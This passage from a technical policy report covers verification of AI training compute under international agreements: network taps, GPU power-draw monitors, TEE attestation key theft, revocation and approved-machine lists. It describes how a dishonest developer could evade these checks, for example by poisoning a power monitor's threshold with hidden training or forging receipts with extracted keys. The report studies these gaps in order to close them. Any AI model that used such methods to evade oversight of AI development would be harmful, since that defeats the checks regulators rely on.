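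A physical tap that the auditor owns still works when every chip's key has leaked. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a cheaper, temporary measure, in which a network card with signed firmware records the traffic and attests to the record. This would be easier to install in existing data centres, but it relies on a device key inside the prover's building, which can be extracted like the others.

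Taps also miss the NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same server, since they record only traffic between servers. A forger might transmit messages saved from an old run while the GPUs did something else. Fresh starting weights from the verifier should prevent this, and a large forbidden run would create traffic of its own. Baker and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to show from a cluster's traffic that the cluster ran only the declared work.

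### Measuring power

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply could help show whether chips were busy. It can't show exactly how many operations they performed, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the prover chooses. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing even a perfect meter would fail to rule out.

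Take a toy machine that declares 100 operations, each of which might honestly use between 1 and 1.5 joules. The verifier must accept a reading of up to 150 joules. A cheater does the declared work for 100 joules and has 50 left. If hidden operations in a cheaper number format use half a joule each, it can do another 100 of them, as long as the machine has time. In general,

hidden operations ≤ spare energy ÷ energy per hidden operation

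and the hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on NVIDIA A100 GPUs and expressed the hidden work as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared format. The last column below applies their fractions to the imaginary site from the compute accounting example, which has a capacity of 1.56 × 10^26 operations and a limit of 10^25 operations on undeclared runs.

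| Case | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude | At the imaginary site |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.16 of capacity | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Schedule built to match the honest energy use | At least 0.41 | At least 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Strictest conditions, including re-execution of the declared work | 0.059 | 0.9 × 10^25 |

In the worst case, the hidden work exceeds the machine's whole capacity because it can use a faster format than the declared work. It falls below the limit only under the strictest conditions, and then only slightly.

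These figures also assume that the declared work ran, which a meter cannot confirm. If the declared run was fabricated, the forbidden run can use all the energy and time that the receipts assign to the declared one. Total power can therefore expose a site that claimed to be training while its chips were idle, but not one that trained a different model from the one it declared.

The pattern of a chip's power draw is more informative than the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an inspector record the draw while checking that the chip runs approved code, and later watch for deviations from that recording. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested the idea on one NVIDIA H200 with a small language model. The declared work was inference and idling. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows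 that contained training, even when the operator disguised it in ways that were new to the monitor. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That is good evidence against a prover that claims to be running finished models while training a new one. It is weaker evidence against a prover that claims a permitted training run, because the claimed and actual runs would both look like training. Kimpson did not test whether current measurements can distinguish one training run from another, or test an operator that adapts its disguise to the monitor.

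A small amount of secret training can corrupt the recording of approved work. When Kimpson added just 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the monitor's alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training. It still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. An inspector therefore needs to know what the chip was running during the recording. If the inspector relies on the chip's own attestation for that, someone with a leaked key can corrupt the power evidence too.

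Power meters and network taps work without the chips' keys, but they need seals and inspections to protect them from the people being checked. Those people can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, whose value depends on how many accomplices a deception needs and how loyal they are. Taking keys from hundreds of servers would require a fair number of engineers, and inspectors could question them about specific mismatches in the power or network records.

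## How far do revocation and lists of approved machines contain a leaked key?

If a failed replay, an odd power record or an engineer's testimony convinces a verifier that a prover has extracted an attestation key, the verifier has to decide which signatures to stop accepting. Rejecting only that key achieves little if the prover has copied a thousand others, but rejecting every chip of the same kind also takes evidence away from innocent owners.

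### One key, one chip, one version or a whole generation

Under its old anonymous EPID scheme, Intel could add single keys and signatures to revocation lists, or revoke a whole group of processors. In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues describe group revocation as the most extreme step because it treats an entire family of products as compromised.

Current chips have individual certificates, which allow finer control. The table lists what each company can do, given how it issues certificates and updates, whether or not it has done so.

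| Target | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA | The verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | Withdraw one processor's certificate for one security version | Unclear | Withdraw the certificate for the GPU's attestation key | Reject that certificate |
| One chip | Withdraw all of that processor's certificates | Unclear | Withdraw the GPU's identity certificate | Reject the chip's identifier |
| One firmware version | Stop rating machines on that version as UpToDate | Release firmware with a higher version number | Stop publishing that firmware's expected values | Require a newer version |
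| One generation | Stop rating any of those processors as UpToDate | Withdraw the certificate for that processor family | Withdraw the certificate for that GPU model | Reject the whole family |

It isn't clear whether AMD would add an individual chip to its list of revoked certificates, and the evidence suggests it might not. Buhren and colleagues wrote that nobody could revoke a static key, and AMD saw no need to act when Shen and Qin reported BadFuse. AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for a chip it knows is compromised, but a thief could have saved copies of the old ones, which are valid for seven years.

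A verifier can block a chip without AMD's help, because a thief cannot disguise it as another chip without a second key. This may also be quicker than revocation by the manufacturer. Sakurai notes that somebody must first report the machine, and the manufacturer may then take time to act.

In an agreement between states, it also matters who decides to disqualify a machine. A government might not accept that a foreign company could disqualify its data centres by editing a list, and the company might hesitate to disqualify a large customer. The parties could avoid both problems by agreeing to rely on the verifier's own list and to treat the manufacturers' lists as advice.

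### How a machine regains trust after a flaw

Manufacturers usually respond to a flaw by replacing keys instead of blocking chips. Intel calls this TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components that must work correctly for a TEE to be secure.

1. Intel writes new microcode that closes the flaw and has a higher security version.
2. Motherboard makers add it to an update for the machine's start-up firmware, the BIOS, because SGX doesn't trust the operating system to install it.
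3. The owner installs the update. The processor derives new keys, and Intel certifies them.
4. Intel lowers the status of machines that still have the old version.
5. Verifiers reject those machines.

A stolen key remains useful until the last step.

Intel went through this process after Foreshadow. The attestation keys were still anonymous in 2018, so a microcode update moved a machine into a different group. Intel's service returned the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE for quotes from machines without the update, which stayed in the old group. To get full trusted status, an owner also had to switch off Hyper-Threading, which lets two programs share a processor core, because a program on the enclave's core could otherwise read the enclave's data.

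The new keys protected only verifiers who required them. PowerDVD, a program that plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, used SGX to guard the keys that decrypt films. Its maker, CyberLink, accepted machines with the out-of-date status, presumably because few users install BIOS updates. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an unpatched Skylake processor with the old Foreshadow attack, then wrote a Python script that imitated the quoting enclave. CyberLink's server accepted the script's quotes and sent the researchers the disc keys. They then played a disc on a Linux computer that was not running SGX.

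### Machines that stayed trusted

The same paper, usually known as SGX.Fail, measured how long the second step takes. Van Schaik and colleagues collected BIOS updates from six large manufacturers and looked for the microcode that fixed six well-known SGX flaws. For each product, they counted the days between a flaw becoming public and a fix becoming available. The typical delay ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 at Lenovo, and the median manufacturer took 52. They assumed that every product that could get a fix got one by the end of the survey, so the real delays were probably longer. Owners still had to install the update after that. By comparison, an earlier study found that 78.8% of ordinary software flaws had a fix by the day they became public.

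Intel can take even longer to do its part. On 9 August 2022, Intel and outside researchers disclosed several flaws, including the one behind ÆPIC Leak. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still rated affected machines as trusted. Intel had planned to lower their status by 7 March 2023, almost seven months after the disclosure.

Van Schaik and colleagues used this gap against Secret Network, a blockchain that encrypts its users' transactions and keeps the master secret inside SGX enclaves. They bought a server with an affected Xeon processor, which passed attestation, and joined the network as an ordinary node. The network sent the master secret to their enclave, and they extracted it along with the server's attestation key. The secret had never changed since the network started, so it could decrypt every past transaction, though they decrypted only their own. After they reported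 this, Intel moved the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines, though for some popular servers and desktops it was January 2023.

One recommendation is for developers to block affected machines as soon as a flaw is known, without waiting for Intel to change the machines' status. Secret Network did this for ÆPIC Leak, but it needed Intel's help to work out which groups contained the vulnerable processors.

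A verifier of training claims should probably follow the same advice, though it would burden honest developers. Suppose a flaw becomes public on the first day of a 90-day run. If the fix takes the median 52 days, the developer will have no acceptable receipts for more than half the run. A large data centre might get fixes sooner, since the survey included makers of home PCs, and Shen and Qin report that operators of AMD servers can load some new firmware and microcode without restarting the machine. But a dishonest prover has a reason to install the fix late, because its stolen key works until the verifier stops accepting the old version, so the verifier has to set the deadline itself and apply it to everyone.

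### When the root seed is known

Renewing keys does not contain a leak on AMD's Milan processors, because an attacker who has used BadFuse to obtain the root seed can compute every future key. The verifier must then either block the chips it knows to be compromised or refuse all Milan chips.

Blocking only the chips known to be compromised is fair but catches almost nobody. Suppose several developers own 10,000 Milan servers between them, and researchers have published the identifiers of three chips they attacked in a laboratory. Blocking those three is easy but does not affect a developer that has secretly attacked a few of its own chips.

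Refusing all Milan processors stops every forger who uses a Milan key, but it also forces honest developers to replace the main processors in their servers or do without signed evidence from them. CyberLink faced a milder form of this choice and continued to accept old machines to avoid losing customers. A regulator would face similar pressure from companies that had spent heavily on the chips.

I see no reliable way to tell which chips have had their secrets extracted. Inspectors could test for the burned fuses that BadFuse leaves behind, but the voltage attack of 2021 obtained keys for every firmware version on the same generation without burning any fuses. A Milan chip that passes inspection could still have had its secrets extracted years ago. For claims about training, the verifier should therefore refuse the whole generation or treat its reports as no better than the owner's word.

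### Nobody reports the theft

Revoking a particular key requires somebody to notice that it has leaked. In most commercial uses, the theft has a victim who might notice. If pirates get a PowerDVD key, for instance, copied films appear online. Van Schaik and colleagues suggested that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups with different disc keys and use traitor tracing, which identifies the key that produced a pirated copy. CyberLink could then revoke that key before the next discs came out.

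A forged training receipt looks normal to the verifier, which expects a receipt from a certain chip and gets one signed with that chip's key. An owner would want to report a key stolen by an outsider, but here the owner extracted the key itself and can keep using the chip normally while forging receipts.

The verifier may still learn of a leak if a whistleblower names the machines or two receipts show the same chip in two places at once. Published research is the most regular source of information, but it shows only that a type of chip is vulnerable, not which owners have exploited the weakness. The verifier will therefore seldom know enough to revoke a single key or chip. It will more often have grounds to reject a whole firmware version or chip generation, which hurts honest owners most.

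Some flaws will also stay secret. Two groups reported Foreshadow to Intel within the same month, so a third group could plausibly have found it and told nobody. A state that found a flaw would have a strong reason to keep it secret, and its forged reports would carry the highest trust status for as long as the flaw stayed unknown to others.

A hostile owner can also turn revocation against the verifier. Under EPID, each listed signature made every honest signer do about 5 milliseconds of extra work per quote. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that 720,000 entries would stretch each attestation in a group to an hour:

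720,000 × 0.005 seconds = 3,600 seconds

An attacker could collect that many keys by spending $36 million on processors at about $50 each. Intel has closed the EPID service, so this exact attack no longer matters. But a government that wanted to get out of an agreement could do something similar for much less by publishing the root seeds of a few Milan chips, which would put pressure on the verifier to reject everyone's Milan evidence.

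### Evidence signed before the discovery

Revocation is also a problem for old evidence. A developer may have finished its training run and signed the receipts a year before anybody learned that the chips were vulnerable. If the verifier rejects everything signed with the old keys, the honest developer has no valid receipts left. If it keeps accepting them, a thief can sign a new receipt with an old key and claim that it dates from last year, because an AMD report contains no date.

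*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running security checks on a company's secret source code inside a TEE, which then signs a certificate linking the code's hash to the results. Customers can rely on the certificate for a long time, so it needs no nonce. If the manufacturer later revokes the firmware version under which the TEE signed it, the certificate is no longer valid and the company has to repeat the checks on a repaired machine.

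Repeating a software check takes little compute, but repeating the large training run in the earlier example would take the developer 13,000 accelerators for another 90 days. Replaying a 3% sample of the segments might be enough to restore confidence, though even that would take some compute.

Timestamps are a cheaper remedy. When a chip signs a receipt, the developer immediately publishes a hash of it in a public log that allows additions but no changes or deletions. Imamura describes one design, the Code Transparency Service, which records signed claims about software and returns proof that each one is in the log. The log doesn't have to reveal the receipt.

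If a flaw becomes public on 1 June, the verifier can keep accepting receipts whose hashes entered the log before that date and reject any that first appear later under the old firmware version. A thief who learns of the flaw in June then cannot invent a run from March, because its receipts' hashes would already have to be in the log. This rule could not have helped Secret Network, where a leaked secret exposed every past transaction.

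A timestamp shows that a receipt existed by a certain date, but not that it was true. A prover who extracted the key in February could log false receipts in March with everybody else's, which makes it difficult to choose the cut-off date. In 2021, researchers could compute Milan keys for every firmware version, and Intel described the weakness behind TEE.fail. A cautious verifier would have to choose the date when the theft first became possible, which might be before the log began.

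A prover could also log several conflicting accounts of the same period and later reveal whichever suits it, much as Imamura warns that a company might run many audits and show only the favourable ones. The prover could log one hash for a run on permitted data, another for a smaller run and another for idle chips. The verifier should require each log entry to name the chip and the period it covers, and allow only one entry per chip and period, so that the prover has to commit to one account at the time. The log also needs a keeper that the prover doesn't control, or several keepers who compare their copies.

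### Lists of approved machines

Revocation lists name the machines that a verifier should reject. After the memory bus attacks in 2025, several groups proposed listing the machines in trusted locations instead. A verifier would then reject quotes from any other machine, even valid ones.

AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) has this effect. It replaces the chip's own key for signing reports. According to Sakurai, a cloud company that has registered with AMD requests a VLEK for a particular machine. AMD derives the VLEK from a seed that it keeps for each cloud company, and the VLEK's certificate shows which company the report came from. AMD seems to intend it only for cloud companies.

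Shen and Qin explain that AMD uses a chip's ordinary key, the VCEK, to protect the VLEK during delivery, so anyone with a leaked VCEK could probably read the VLEK when it arrives. A seed for each company would let AMD give the same VLEK to all of that company's machines on the same firmware. If AMD does this, a single theft might let the thief sign for any of those machines.

Intel proposes Platform Ownership Endorsements. *Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, explains that each machine generates an identifier when its owner installs it, and the owner signs a statement that the identifier belongs to a machine in its inventory. The verifier can already trace every quote to an identifier, so it only has to check that identifier against the owner's statement. Any owner, including a small hosting company, can issue these endorsements. An employee of the blockchain company Ritual reported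 earlier this year, in the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, that the tools had not yet shipped, but by September Sakurai described them as part of Intel's attestation package.

If the owner resets the machine to its factory state, the identifier changes and the old endorsement no longer matches. An honest hosting company that suspects an intruder can therefore reset the machine and endorse it again, after which quotes forged with the stolen key will fail. This is better than waiting for Intel, but it works only if the owner wants the forgeries to fail.

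Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance keep a shared register that matches chip identifiers to physical locations, rather than relying on one owner's signature. Sakurai reports that registering a machine can involve visits by members, tamper-evident radio tags and a majority vote. According to the forum post, only the most basic level was working, in which people check each processor in person, and there was no public register that outsiders could search. The post also argues that checking every processor by hand would not scale.

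Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, is the simplest to adopt. An organisation signs a certificate for each of its chips' permanent identifiers and publishes its own revocation list, so it can revoke a machine without asking the manufacturer. Sakurai chose the identifier over the attestation key because the key changes with every security update. The prototype covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs, though Sakurai had to test the Arm version in an emulator. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

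| List | Who vouches for the machine | Chips | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD | AMD product |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | Specification and first tools |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations together | Mainly Intel so far | Checks in person only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype |

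Lists of approved machines limit the damage from some leaked keys. The manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from, so the verifier will reject a key from an unlisted server even if the forger copies the rest of the evidence perfectly. A prover therefore could not buy a second-hand server, extract its key and pass the server off as part of a declared data centre. If the verifier wants a separate signature from each of 1,600 servers, the stolen keys must all come from 1,600 listed machines that inspectors can visit.

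### When the operator is the prover

Who puts the machines on the list matters more than the list's technical design. Apart from the Alliance's register, each of these lists relies on the company that runs the machines to vouch for them. VLEK and Platform Ownership Endorsements show that a known company holds the hardware, and TEE Anchor leaves physical security to the organisation that signs. If that organisation is the prover, it can sign a list of its own chips and extract their keys, and every forged report will match the list.

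*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme, separate from the Alliance's register, that links a TEE's quote to a security chip certified by the cloud company. The scheme explicitly assumes that the data centre is a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", on the grounds that a company caught attacking its own machines would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for a cloud company whose customer's data is at stake, but a developer that wants to hide a forbidden training run is not disinterested, and a government may have no customers to lose.

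Even an honestly compiled list goes out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a data-centre operator could remove an endorsed machine and attack it elsewhere, and that the machine's reports would remain valid until the endorsement expired or the operator corrected its inventory. A dishonest prover could easily avoid the cameras at the declared site this way.

### A neutral host

Imamura proposes that a neutral third party host the signing machine, because TEE.fail showed that a party with a motive to cheat should not have physical access to it. The host must have no reason to forge certificates for the developer or to steal the developer's code. Imamura suggests cloud companies, whose data centres have strict access controls and often secret locations. His prototype runs a Python security scanner in an SGX enclave on Microsoft's cloud, but so far he has tested only how it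 produces certificates, not whether the hosting arrangement prevents cheating.

The proposal suits small jobs. Scanning source code takes one server, and the developer can send the code in encrypted form. To check training claims, a neutral host could replay sampled segments on several hundred H100s, a setup similar to the separate trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose.

Moving the whole training run to a neutral host would go further, because the prover would not hold any of the keys. Some developers already rent their chips, so this would not be entirely new. But the host would need about 13,000 accelerators for a run of 10^26 operations, and few organisations have that many. The largest cloud companies also train advanced models themselves or hold stakes in developers that do, so they would be poor choices for a neutral host.

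Governments can also put pressure on a host. According to the forum post, the United States can demand records through national security letters, which forbid a company from telling its customer, and it issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters do not order a company to forge a receipt, but a foreign government would have reason to doubt the neutrality of a company under American law.

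One answer is to have two hosts, one chosen by each side, replay the same segments. According to the forum post, guarantees of correctness get stronger as more operators repeat a job, because one honest operator is enough to reveal a mismatch. But secrecy gets weaker, because each added operator might leak the data. A developer would have to let a host picked by its rival handle parts of its weights and training data, protected only by the kind of chip that TEE.fail broke. The parties would probably have to agree on guards from both sides at each host, which would amount to building the jointly secured cluster that Baker and colleagues describe.

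### A neutral endorser

In a less demanding arrangement, the prover keeps the chips and inspectors sign the list. The inspectors would visit each server, confirm its identifier, seal the case and issue the endorsement themselves.

The prover could have extracted the keys before the inspectors came. On Intel's machines, the inspectors could deal with this by having each machine reset to its factory state while they watched, then endorsing its new identifier. Sakurai suggests such resets when an organisation first installs its machines, to protect against tampering in the supply chain. AMD's root seed cannot change, so a chip that the prover attacked before the visit would remain compromised. Sakurai leaves resettable identifiers to future work.

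If each server took 15 minutes, one team would need 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour working days, to endorse the 1,600 servers in the earlier example. Every replacement server would need another visit.

Keeping the endorsement meaningful is harder, because the prover still has the machines after the inspectors leave. The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes on one server, so no realistic expiry date would come soon enough to prevent it. The seals and cameras therefore have to work all the time to keep the prover away from the keys. If they failed for an afternoon, the prover could extract the keys from several servers, whose signatures and endorsements would remain valid.
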